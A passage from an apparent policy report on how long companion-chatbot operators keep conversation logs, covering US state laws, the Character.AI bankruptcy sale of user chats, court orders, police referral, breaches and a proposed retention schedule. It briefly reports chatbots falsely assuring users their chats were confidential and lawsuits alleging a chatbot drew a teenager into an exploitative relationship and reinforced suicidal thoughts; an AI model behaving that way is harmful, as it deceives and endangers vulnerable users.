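California's first law would produce only the top row, which doesn't show which service was better. Colorado's draft adds the share that were correct, which makes B look excellent although it missed four out of five people in danger. The last row matters most for safety but is the hardest to obtain, because the missed cases are scattered among conversations that the software did not flag. At service B, about one unflagged conversation in 2,500 is a missed case, so the operator would have to check roughly 250,000 to find 100.

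It could do so without an archive by screening a random sample of conversations the same day with a second, more sensitive detector. An outside auditor could choose the days without warning, which would make the figures much harder to manipulate.

An auditor who arrives in 2029 will find it harder to assess how well the software worked in 2028. If the operator has kept the old software and its test conversations, the auditor can run the test again. But the test may not resemble what people were writing in 2028, and only real conversations from that year could show whether it does. The modest sample of older conversations kept for testing new classifiers would also work for this purpose. Regulators should probably want operators to keep at least that sample, since a company that evaluates its own software and then destroys all the records gives others little reason to trust the results.

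Counts and test results aren't enough to decide a lawsuit about what a chatbot told one person. California's rule for children requires the relevant conversations to be preserved once something has gone wrong. The state laws described here contain no equivalent for adults. Lawmakers could extend the California rule to adults who report a harm and agree to have their conversations preserved.

Operators can meet most of the laws' requirements by publishing their protocols, counts and test results, if a regulator can check these against a small sample of conversations. The laws give operators good reasons to keep some conversations for a while. An operator that keeps all of them does so by choice and still has to justify it under the Fair Information Practices.

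### What privacy groups propose

Some privacy groups want both stricter regulation of chatbots and limits on the use of logs. Their main proposal is a model state law, which the children's advocacy group Fairplay describes in *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026). The bill would set strict safety-by-design requirements covering compulsive use, suicidality and emotional dependence. It would also limit training on users' data, require a warrant for police access and require companies to publish safety metrics.

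EPIC, another of the bill's backers, stresses that it would stop companies from using chats to target advertising. According to EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, it would also restrict the use of personal data so that chatbots are less able to manipulate people through companion-like features. On this view, the log is part of the danger, because a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce can use that memory to keep her talking as well as to comfort her.

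The bill would also define chatbots as products and make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause. Liability doesn't require a particular way of preventing harm, so in principle an operator can choose the least intrusive method that works. Privacy advocates disagree about what would happen in practice, as a dispute in New Jersey shows.

EPIC supports New Jersey's chatbot bill, A5607, which it says is based on a model bill. It argues that strong liability is necessary because the big chatbot companies have repeatedly failed to put users' safety before profit. The privacy objection appears in a Reclaim the Net headline that EPIC reposted in November 2026, *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?*

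A company facing lawsuits could well watch its users more closely and keep all its logs in case it has to defend itself. But liability also gives it reasons to delete them, since the logs can be used to prove a family's case as easily as the company's, and a breach would bring more lawsuits. Whether an operator keeps or deletes its logs will depend on who has to prove what in court and on whether judges hold missing records against it.

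A liability law could specify in advance that an operator will not be penalised for deleting conversations on a published schedule, provided it preserves the relevant ones as soon as it learns of a serious harm. Without such a clause, the company's lawyers will decide how much to keep, and they are unlikely to recommend keeping less.

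## What happens to stored logs: sale, court orders, police referral and leaks

An operator can promise to use stored conversations only for safety, but it may not be able to keep that promise. Buyers, courts, police and thieves want the conversations for their own purposes. Their attempts to get them test the OECD's use limitation, security and accountability principles in practice.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

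Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep trading under a court's supervision while it deals with its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company invited bids for substantially all its assets, free of existing claims as far as the law allows. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

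The assets included the users' conversations, because the company stores every exchange on its servers (TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). Since 2005, US bankruptcy law has restricted such sales if the company has told customers that it won't transfer their personal data to outsiders and that policy is in force on the day it files for bankruptcy. The company can sell the data against that policy only after the court hears from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on the sale, and finds no sign that the sale would break other laws.

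Character.AI revised its privacy policy on 1 July. The company was already trying to sell its assets by then, according to a filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee called the policy "ambiguous". The revised policy allowed the transfer of personal data if somebody bought the company, and the Trustee wanted to know whether earlier versions had also allowed this and how the company had told users about the changes.

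The company argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). State attorneys general pointed out that the policy also told users the company did not sell personal information for money. Both can be true, because a company can refuse to sell lists of users to advertisers and still transfer its records when the business is sold. But few users would have worked that out, and a policy revised three months before a bankruptcy is weak evidence of what someone expected when she confided in a chatbot in 2023.

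The chatbots had also told users that their conversations were confidential. The Trustee quoted one that described itself as "a safe, confidential space". Another, posing as a therapist, told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that the attorneys general cited that promise to the court.

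No employee wrote those lines, and the company could say its characters are fictional. That defence is reasonable for a pirate character but weak for a "therapist" character answering a sincere question about who can read the chat. An operator can fix most of the problem by making every character answer privacy questions based on the real privacy policy.

### The ombudsman, the bidder and the objection

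The Trustee asked for an ombudsman on 27 October, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. At a hearing three days later, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it. The court later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November, 13 days before the auction, the Trustee named Lucy Thomson. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* describes Thomson's task as reviewing any proposed sale that involves user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets.

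The company divided its assets in two. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and intellectual property, but not the app or the chat histories. The company filed a model contract for everything else on 5 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data.

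On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as its "stalking horse", the opening bidder whose offer sets the minimum price. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on certain liabilities, and would receive $350,000 if another bidder won. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret because the information was commercially sensitive.

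Judge Shannon approved the opening bidder on 24 November, after the company had named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The Trustee and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the choice of bidder, a much narrower matter than whether the chats should be transferred at all. Still, for ten days users could not know who might soon control their conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the OECD's openness and accountability principles.

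By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. They objected that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policy and refuse users' requests to erase their data. The buyer could later transfer the conversations to an affiliate or resell them, and according to the Illinois Attorney General, it would not have to tell the court or the users. The coalition asked the judge to reject the proposed terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and attach conditions to protect users.

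The sale also included the risk scores of users the company had flagged. The coalition does not explain what the scores measured. If they identified people who had talked about suicide, nothing in the contract would stop a new owner from using the scores for marketing.

Experts disagreed about how free the buyer would be. Sydney Saubestre, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley in October that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer, though the buyer could offer users incentives to accept a new one. The attorneys general reached their more alarming conclusion a few weeks later, when they had the proposed contract to read. That makes their reading better evidence about this sale, but they were also arguing a case. The judge can settle the point by writing the obligations into his order.

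### The auction and what it left undecided

On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Immersive Holdings will get the platform if that deal falls through. Judge Shannon had not ruled on the sale by 5 December. He had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete the deal around the end of the month.

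In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep running the platform and that users' information would transfer so that users could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. It added that no accounts of under-18 users, or data associated with them, would transfer.

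The company has a point about people who still use the service. A woman who talks to the same character every night probably wants to keep her history, and deleting it would hurt her too. Moving it to the new owner serves the purpose she supplied it for.

That reasoning doesn't cover people who have left. The Trustee put monthly users at 12 million worldwide, and the sale involves more than 21 million US accounts. Even if every active user were American and had one account, at least nine million US accounts would be idle, and nobody needs their histories to continue a conversation. Saubestre suggests that customers should at least have to opt in before a buyer receives their data. Under that rule, active users could keep their companions with one click, and the buyer would not receive the histories from idle accounts.

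The exclusion of under-18 accounts is a real concession, but it may be narrower than it sounds:

- A user who is now 19 may have written most of her chats at 16. The attorneys general objected to the sale of chats that people created as minors, whatever their age today.
- A child who gave a false birth date may count as an adult.
- The company didn't announce that it would delete the chats that stay behind.

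Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, so by the time of the bankruptcy it held many conversations that the children could no longer continue. It might have needed some of them for lawsuits and investigations, but surely not the chats from all 2.1 million accounts. If it had deleted the rest when it closed that part of the service, there would have been much less data to dispute.

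Leaving chats out of the sale may not remove them from the models. Jones notes that the company acknowledges in its training documentation that it trains on users' interactions. Models sometimes retain personal details from their training data, and people can sometimes extract those details. The coalition wants the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. It cites cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any model built with data from children under 13 on their weight-loss programme.

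Deleting all of Character.AI's models might destroy most of the business. A narrower order would require knowing which models were trained on which data. According to the states, the company told its proposed buyer that it had records of this, so the ombudsman or an expert could check them before the sale closes.

The judge also has to consider the creditors, who want the best price. The whole cash bid, which includes the app, the brand, the models and 58 contracts, comes to about $1.18 per US account. Strict conditions on the chats could reduce what the creditors receive, but the total at stake is small relative to the number of people affected.

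### Court orders

A court can make an operator keep logs it promised to delete, even if the company is financially healthy. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be deleting the evidence.

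OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode this for most consumer accounts but exempted ChatGPT's enterprise customers and customers whose contracts provided for no retention. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had saved during that period.

In November 2025, in the same case, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that users had not deleted, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of the conversations related to the case, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

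OpenAI didn't breach the use limitation principle by obeying the court order, because the OECD text allows disclosure by authority of law. The users had done nothing wrong, but a person who told ChatGPT about her miscarriage and then deleted the chat was caught up in a dispute about newspaper articles. The judge had to consider whether the records might be relevant and whether producing them was proportionate, and OpenAI's original reason for keeping them had little bearing on the decision.

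The exemption for customers with no-retention contracts suggests that not storing text is the best protection against such an order, though not a complete one. In a 2007 copyright case, a federal magistrate in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file-sharers, to start saving user data that had existed only in its servers' temporary memory. A court could in principle give a similar order to a company that checks messages live and then discards them. But that would require a deliberate decision to start recording people, and the order could not recover earlier conversations.

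### Police referral and contextual integrity

An operator may also go to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a case to law enforcement if its human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

One way to judge such a policy is contextual integrity, a theory that the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. She defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy or control. Describing a flow requires five details: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is passed on. A doctor who sends test results to a specialist respects the norms of medicine, but she violates them if she sends the same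 results to the patient's employer.

Under the theory, it matters that users shared their conversations with a companion, on the understanding that the company would run it. Selling the conversations changes the recipient and perhaps the terms on which they were shared, and giving them to publishers' lawyers changes both. It is therefore not enough to reply that users "already shared" them with a company.

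The answer on police referral is less clear because companion chatbots are too new to have settled norms. If the nearest comparison is a therapist, a narrow exception to confidentiality seems right. Since a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff*, many US states have required or allowed therapists to act on a serious threat to an identifiable person. Most friends would also act on such a threat. If the nearest comparison is a diary, nobody should read the logs at all. Operators also shape the norms, and a company that advertises its chatbot as a confidant can't fairly apply the norms of a public forum when that suits it.

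Companion AI is probably most like a friend or therapist, because it replies to the user. That comparison supports reporting a credible plan to kill someone, but not a user's drug use, immigration status or angry fantasy about her boss.

The case for referral became much stronger after an attacker killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the account did not meet its threshold for referral. It later told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now refer such an account.

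Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. If it could have, the decision that mattered was the one in June, when reviewers had the messages in front of them. OpenAI didn't need years of everyone's conversations to make that decision. The stored account did help after the attack, because OpenAI could give investigators what it had.

Looser criteria also produce more mistakes, and false alarms are an even bigger problem than with suicide because planned violence is probably much rarer. If 100 of a service's 10 million users were planning an attack, a classifier that wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false flags. Human reviewers have to remove nearly all of them before anyone calls the police. Sending armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime story, or who is in a mental health crisis, can be dangerous.

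Police can also demand logs with a warrant. When US prosecutors charged a man in October 2025 with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited an image of a burning city that he had asked ChatGPT to create. An operator has much less choice about complying with a warrant than about making a referral. It can insist on proper legal process and disclose no more than the warrant covers, but it can't refuse on the grounds that it kept the conversation for safety.

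### Staff access and leaks

In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator published a report on four companion services. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, reported having no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators, according to a summary by the legal news service MLex (2026).

A small operator with nobody assigned to review logs has a weaker claim to need them for safety review. At a company with a handful of employees, a developer fixing a fault may well also have access to the whole database, including the logs. This is an inference about small companies in general, and neither service is known to have misused its users' chats.

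In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of giving employees and contractors broad access to customers' private videos. It said one employee had watched thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women, including some in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had a plausible reason to let some staff view some videos, but it failed to limit who could see which ones. A companion-AI operator could easily make the same mistake with conversation logs.

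Leaks of companion chats are well documented. In 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an unprotected server belonging to the maker of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Anyone with the server's address could read the traffic. The server exposed data from about 400,000 users, including over 43 million messages (roughly a hundred per user) and more than 600,000 images and videos. The data contained no names but included IP addresses and device identifiers, which can help trace a person. The company secured the server after the researchers reported it. Criminals could have copied the data before then, but nobody has shown that they did.

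In September 2024, a hacker breached Muah.AI, a sexual companion service, and took data linking about 1.9 million email addresses to users' descriptions of the companions they wanted. Many of the addresses contained people's real names. Some of the descriptions concerned the sexual abuse of children, so the breach also revealed what the service had been letting users ask for.

The security principle calls for reasonable safeguards. An open server clearly fails that test, but a company can have reasonable safeguards and still suffer a breach. The harm also depends on how much the company had stored. If an operator deletes unflagged text after a week, a breach can expose only a week of it, however bad the security.

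### Can safety logs be held to their purpose?

These cases suggest a general argument against keeping logs for safety. A company may intend to use its logs only for safety, but it cannot guarantee this, because a buyer, judge, detective or thief who gets them may use them for something else. The longer the logs are kept, the more likely it is that one of these people will get them.

The argument is strong, but the evidence for it is less direct than it looks, because only the risk scores were clearly kept for safety monitoring. Character.AI kept most of its conversations so that users could continue them, and the 20 million chats in the copyright case came from ChatGPT's ordinary logs. The cases show that stored conversations tend to be used or exposed in ways that go beyond their original purpose, whatever it was.

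The danger a safety copy adds depends on whether the user's full chat history is still on the server. If it is, a second copy of one flagged exchange makes little difference to a thief. Once she deletes her history, the safety copy may be the only one left, and it consists of the worst thing she wrote. The operator then bears nearly all the responsibility for its existence.

Several protections could hold the logs closer to their purpose. They don't all work against the same threats:

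| Protection | Sale | Court order or warrant | Misuse by staff | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise in the privacy policy | If the court enforces it | No | Little | No |
| A statute limiting use | Yes | Only if it covers legal demands | Deters it | No |
| A separate, restricted store | If the sale leaves it out | No | Yes | Partly |
| Encryption, with the operator holding the key | No | No | Partly | Often |
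| Encryption, with an outsider holding part of the key | Yes | Slows it down | Yes | Yes, if only one part leaks |
| Prompt deletion | Yes | Yes, for text already gone | Yes | Yes, for text already gone |

A privacy promise can survive a bankruptcy if somebody enforces it. When the online toy shop Toysmart failed in 2000, it tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. The FTC and the states intervened, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. More recently, the buyer of the genetic testing company 23andMe promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Both outcomes required regulators to notice and act, which they may not do for an app with a few thousand users.

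A statute can protect logs more than a contract can because it can bind courts. In the United States, researchers who study sensitive subjects such as drug use can have a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally prevents anyone from forcing them to identify participants in legal proceedings. Participants can still consent to disclosure. Lawmakers could give safety records the same protection, so that a user could release her own conversations but a newspaper's lawyers could not demand them. If users could not consent to disclosure, the law would mainly protect operators from the people they had harmed.

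An operator can keep flagged excerpts apart from accounts, as earlier sections recommended, and leave them out of any sale, though Character.AI did the opposite. Separation protects people less than it seems to when the excerpts are long. Saubestre warns that detailed chats over several months can identify someone even without a name.

**Deletion on insolvency.** An operator could promise to destroy its safety logs if it goes bankrupt, but by then it may not be allowed to. US bankruptcy law generally disregards contract terms that take away a company's property because it has become insolvent, and a court may treat the logs as property that belongs to the creditors. A failing company is also quite likely to face lawsuits, and it mustn't destroy the evidence. A statute could solve the first problem. For the second, an independent custodian could hold the records that relate to a known complaint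 while the operator deletes the rest. Routine deletion while the company is financially healthy is still more dependable than a promise to delete the logs at bankruptcy.

Ordinary encryption protects logs on a stolen disk, but not from an employee with access, a buyer who acquires the keys along with the servers, or a judge who orders the company to decrypt them. If only the user holds the key, the text is much safer, but safety staff can't review it. A compromise is to split the key between the operator and an outside body, so that neither can open a record alone. Reviewers would have to give a reason for each record they open. A buyer would get only half of the key, and the outside body could destroy its half when the review period ended, making the text unreadable even if a backup survived. This would be slower and more expensive, and a court could still order both parties to cooperate.

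With these protections, an operator could probably store a small number of flagged conversations for a few weeks and prevent their use for other purposes. The argument largely holds for a permanent archive of everyone's chats, because every protection except deletion would have to keep working for as long as the archive existed.

### When the logs expose the operator

Stored conversations have also been some of the best evidence against the companies that keep them. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, she relied on his conversations with its chatbots. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The case has since settled. At least seven families have sued the company, and the lawsuits hastened its financial decline, according to Smalley.

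Safety scores can be evidence too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. In their lawsuit, they alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company had not stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. If the allegation is right, the flags are relevant to what the company could have known, in addition to the conversations' record of what the chatbot told him.

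A strict deletion rule could therefore help a careless operator. If the operator erases every transcript and score within days, a family may find the conversation on their daughter's phone but have no way to prove that the company's software had flagged it. An operator could address this by keeping a small record of when the software raised a flag, how serious it was and what the company did, without any of the text. The record would still be sensitive, but it would reveal far less to a buyer or a thief than the conversation would.

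The attorneys general face the same conflict in the Character.AI case. They want children's chats kept out of the sale, but those chats include the sexual conversations that help show how the company treated children. The company can exclude the chats from the sale without destroying them all immediately. The court could have an independent custodian keep the chats needed for the investigations and lawsuits, bar any commercial use of them, and set a date for deleting the rest.

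## Retention limits that follow from the principles

An operator can't lose, sell or surrender a conversation it has already deleted, so how soon it deletes conversations matters more than most other safeguards. Storage limitation is the rule that an organisation should keep data in identifiable form no longer than necessary for the purpose it serves. Neither the OECD nor the EU set a fixed period for this rule.

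### Why the texts give no number

None of the eight principles in the OECD's current text requires an organisation to delete data unless someone has successfully challenged the data. The closest thing to a storage limit is in the memorandum published with the 1980 Guidelines, where the OECD's experts wrote that once data no longer serve a purpose, it "may be necessary" to erase or anonymise them, "if it is practicable". By its own terms, the memorandum cannot change the meaning of the Guidelines.

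The experts hedged because they were writing about nearly every kind of personal record, public and private, and did not want governments to apply the Guidelines mechanically. They also pointed out that some old data remain useful, for instance in archives or in studies that follow people for years. The 2013 revision added that an organisation should fit its privacy programme to the scale and sensitivity of its operations. That suggests keeping a companion AI's transcripts for less time than a shop's delivery addresses, but it does not establish how much less.

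Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR sets a firmer rule, that a company may keep data that identify people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purposes, with an exception for public archives, research and statistics under proper safeguards. No single time limit could work, because the rule covers both a pension record needed for forty years and an address a courier needs for a week. Under the GDPR's preamble, each company should set its own time limits for deletion or periodic review. A court can still find that a company kept data too long when no limit was written down, as happened to Digi after it forgot about a test database for 18 months.

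### How long operators keep conversations now

Christakis compared the policies and settings of five general chatbots in February 2026. Some of the longest retention periods had little to do with safety. Anthropic may keep a user's chats with its chatbot, Claude, for up to five years if she lets the company train on them, compared with 30 days if she refuses.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* confirms both periods, but the 30 days are only the time Anthropic takes to erase a chat from its systems after the user deletes it. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training. The company gives no expiry date for chats that users don't delete. Christakis recommends that retention not depend on the training choice at all. This seems right, since a user who agrees to training has not necessarily thought about retention.

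| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 5 years in training data if she allows it | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Gemini | Up to 72 hours if the user has turned activity storage off | Up to 3 years, even if she deletes her activity |
| ChatGPT | Temporary chats about 30 days | No separate period stated |
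| Grok | Private chats about 30 days | No separate period stated |
| Replika | Text 24 months; photos, video and voice 12 months | As long as the account lasts, or longer if there may be a dispute |
| Character.AI | No maximum stated | No maximum stated |

Google can keep reviewed Gemini chats after a user deletes her activity because it has disconnected them from her account. This protects her identity to some extent, but it also puts the text beyond her control.

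Anthropic keeps safety scores for seven years, the longest period in the table. Christakis explains that old scores help the company see whether a classifier has started to raise flags more or less often. Monthly counts would show that too, without recording which users triggered the classifier. Keeping flagged text for two years is easier to defend, at least on a general assistant. That period applies when Anthropic's systems flag a breach of its usage policy, and someone who has used Claude to write malware may try again a year later. A companion operator has no similar reason to keep flagged text from a user who was suicidal.

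Replika's privacy policy has improved on retention. The Garante found no storage periods in the version in force in February 2023, and the current version has about a dozen. Luka deletes profiles and memories within 60 days after an account closes, and it limits the conversation history as the table shows. However, those limits apply to data Luka holds to provide the chat. For keeping users safe, it relies mainly on legitimate interests, and it keeps most data in that category for as long as its contract with the user lasts. It may keep the data longer if there is a dispute or "a risk that such dispute might arise". Read literally, this would let Luka remove a message from a user's history after two years and keep a safety copy for ten. Almost any conversation carries some risk of a dispute, so the extension has no clear end.

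The same policy's rule for age checks is a much better model. When a user proves her age with a selfie, the face scan is kept only until the check is complete, and never more than 24 hours. Luka keeps the result, recorded as an age band, the method and the time. An operator could treat a flagged conversation similarly, by reviewing it, recording the outcome and deleting the text.

Character.AI's policy set no maximum retention period in March, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy* (2026). ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which the company may keep some information for legal compliance and "to secure our Services", even when a user asks for deletion. According to Terms.Law, a legal information site, the company keeps teenagers' data on the same terms as adults' unless a regional law protects it. These terms did not require Character.AI to shrink the archive that it later put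 up for auction.

### Periods in comparable laws

Lawmakers have dealt with similar records before, though some of their numbers are minimums.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which applies to children under 13, gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of its amendments. Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices* explains that a company must now have a written retention policy for children's data. The policy must include a timeframe for deletion, and the company may not keep the data indefinitely. But the rule still sets no fixed time limit, as The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* points out, so the company chooses how long to keep the data.

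The six months that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems' event records are a minimum, and data protection law can override them.

A closer comparison is the EU's temporary law that lets messaging companies voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse, as an exception to the EU's rules on confidential communications. In its original 2021 form, a company could store only the material it suspected, for listed purposes such as reporting it or letting the user appeal, and for no more than 12 months after detection. The law lapsed earlier this year. In July the EU reinstated it until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*, and lawmakers are still working on longer-term rules (CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026)). The law is about messages between people, so it doesn't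 cover companion chats, but it shows that lawmakers can permit very broad scanning and still limit what companies store.

European regulators' 2020 guidance on security cameras is stricter. A shop should normally erase its footage within a few days, because a shopkeeper will usually notice vandalism within a day or two. The longer the shop keeps footage beyond 72 hours, the better its justification must be. A companion-AI operator can likewise base its retention limit on how soon somebody would notice the harm.

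### A method for setting the limit

An operator can build a limit for each kind of record by adding up three periods:

longest period = time for the harm to show + time to review it + time to contest the result

The total is a maximum, and the operator should delete the record sooner if it has served its purpose. Any of the three periods can be zero. If software has flagged a reply, the harm is already apparent, so only the time for review and contest remains. The contest period is zero if nobody has made a decision about the user, because she has nothing to contest.

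**Time to show.** For harms that come to light through complaints, this is the time people take to complain. Suppose that half of all complaints arrive within three days of the conversation, half of the rest within the next three days, and so on. The share that has arrived after *t* days is then

1 − 2^(−*t*/3)

By this calculation, keeping logs for one week would cover 80% of complaints, two weeks would cover 96%, and 30 days would cover 99.9%. Going from one week to two covers another 16 complaints in every hundred but doubles the amount of text at risk. Going from two weeks to 30 days covers about four more and roughly doubles the text again. In practice, some complaints will probably arrive much later, because a family may discover a chat months after a death. No short retention period will cover those cases, so they need a different kind of record.

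The time to review depends on staffing. If software sends reviewers 2,000 excerpts a day and each takes five minutes, the operator needs about 24 people reading for seven hours a day. With 18, it would fall behind by nearly 500 excerpts a day and have almost 7,000 unread after two weeks. The operator should then hire more reviewers or raise the threshold for flagging. A backlog should not extend the retention limit, because the worst-staffed companies would then keep sensitive text the longest. Deleting unread excerpts on time would hide the failure to review them, so the operator should publish how many it deletes unread.

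The operator should keep the excerpt long enough for the user to contest the decision. This period should start when the operator tells her about the decision, because she can't challenge one she doesn't know about. Thirty days seems reasonable. If she objects, the operator should keep the excerpt until it has answered her.

On its own, the formula would justify keeping everyone's transcripts for ten years if a harm took ten years to appear. Data minimisation prevents this by requiring the operator to first choose the least revealing record that would show the harm. Records kept longer should contain less, so an operator might keep transcripts for a week and weekly labels for half a year.

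### A worked schedule

The following schedule is for a hypothetical companion service with 10 million conversations a day. The three numbers in brackets are the times to show, review and contest. A real operator would replace them with its own measurements.

| Record | Longest period | Who may open it | Reason for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged transcripts | 7 days (7 + 0 + 0) | Nobody, unless a complaint or late alarm points to the conversation | Catches most prompt complaints |
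| Random audit sample, 3,000 a month, without names | 27 months (24 + 3 + 0) | A few trained reviewers and an outside auditor | Covers a two-year audit cycle and tests of new classifiers |
| Flagged excerpts | 44 days (0 + 14 + 30), or until a reviewer clears them | Trained reviewers, with a log of each access, and the user | The harm has already shown |
| Weekly safety scores for one user | 226 days (182 + 14 + 30) | Software, and a reviewer after an alarm | Dependence may take six months to show |
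| Record of a flag and the response, without text | 2 years (2 years + 0 + 0) | Legal staff or a court, once there is a claim | Matches California's usual time limit for injury lawsuits |
| Aggregate counts | No limit | Anyone | Not personal data if the groups are large enough |
| Material under legal hold | Until the hold ends | A small legal team | The law overrides the ordinary period |

The schedule covers only what the operator keeps for safety, not the chat history it stores for the user.

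At any time the operator would hold about 70 million unflagged conversations from the past week, 81,000 conversations in the audit sample and, at 2,000 a day, at most 88,000 flagged excerpts. The week of unflagged conversations makes up more than 99% of the stored conversations and is the hardest part to justify, because it includes everybody. If nearly all complaints come from people who still have their own chat history, the operator should stop keeping that week of conversations. In Europe, users should be able to refuse both this storage and the audit sample, though refusals would make the sample somewhat less representative.

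The audit sample is kept longer than any other text, but it includes only a tiny share of each month's conversations, because 3,000 are enough to give a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one in a thousand. Reviewers must also remove identifying details from the text itself. If they can't do that without ruining a conversation, they should replace it with another.

When a reviewer clears a flag, the operator deletes the excerpt, removes the flag from the user's weekly scores and keeps only an anonymous count of mistaken flags. When the reviewer confirms a fault, staff can rewrite the exchange as an invented test case, which they may keep indefinitely.

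### What a legal hold changes

A legal hold is a duty to preserve records because of an actual or expected lawsuit. It suspends deletion of the records it covers, even if the operator has promised to delete them by a certain time. In US federal courts, a company that loses electronic evidence it should have preserved can face penalties, and the most severe apply only if it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A company that deleted a conversation on its normal schedule, before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, generally faces much less risk of penalties.

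A hold doesn't permit new uses of the data. During the copyright case over ChatGPT, OpenAI said that it stored the preserved chats separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them. A companion operator should do the same, and keep held conversations away from staff who train models or enforce rules. The ordinary retention period should keep running during the hold, so that the operator doesn't gain another 44 days. When the hold ends, the operator should promptly delete anything whose period has run out.

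Deciding how far a legal hold should reach is harder. An operator that several families have sued can reasonably expect more lawsuits, but it doesn't know who will bring them. Its lawyers might conclude that every conversation is potential evidence and put a hold on all of them, which would create a permanent archive. Replika's clause about the risk of a dispute could allow this. A hold should cover only conversations connected to a particular claim, person or incident, such as those of a user whose family has complained or those affected by a known fault. If a court orders a broader hold, the operator has to comply, but it can tell its users about the order and ask the judge to narrow it.

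### Dependence that takes six months to show

Suppose a companion discourages a user from seeing her friends in one session out of 20 during her first month, and in eight out of 20 during her sixth. By then, the safety store no longer holds her early transcripts, so they can't reveal the change. The running score described earlier wouldn't reveal it either, because each session's weight halves after about seven more sessions, so for someone who chats daily the score mostly reflects the past few weeks.

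Weekly scores show the pattern, since software can compare her first month with her latest and raise an alarm. A reviewer can then read the past week's text or ask her permission to read the history in her account. If she has deleted that history, nobody can find out how the pattern began. That is a real loss, but the operator still knows enough to warn her and correct the chatbot.

The schedule works less well for kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet, because there is no label to record. For those, the operator needs volunteers who let it keep their linked conversations for a year or more. Even without any text, 226 days of scores amount to a record of each user's emotional life, so the operator should let users see their scores and turn scoring off. Some of those who turn it off may be the most dependent, but if users can't refuse, the operator is keeping a second record of them that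 is less visible than their conversations.

### A fault found a year after the model was withdrawn

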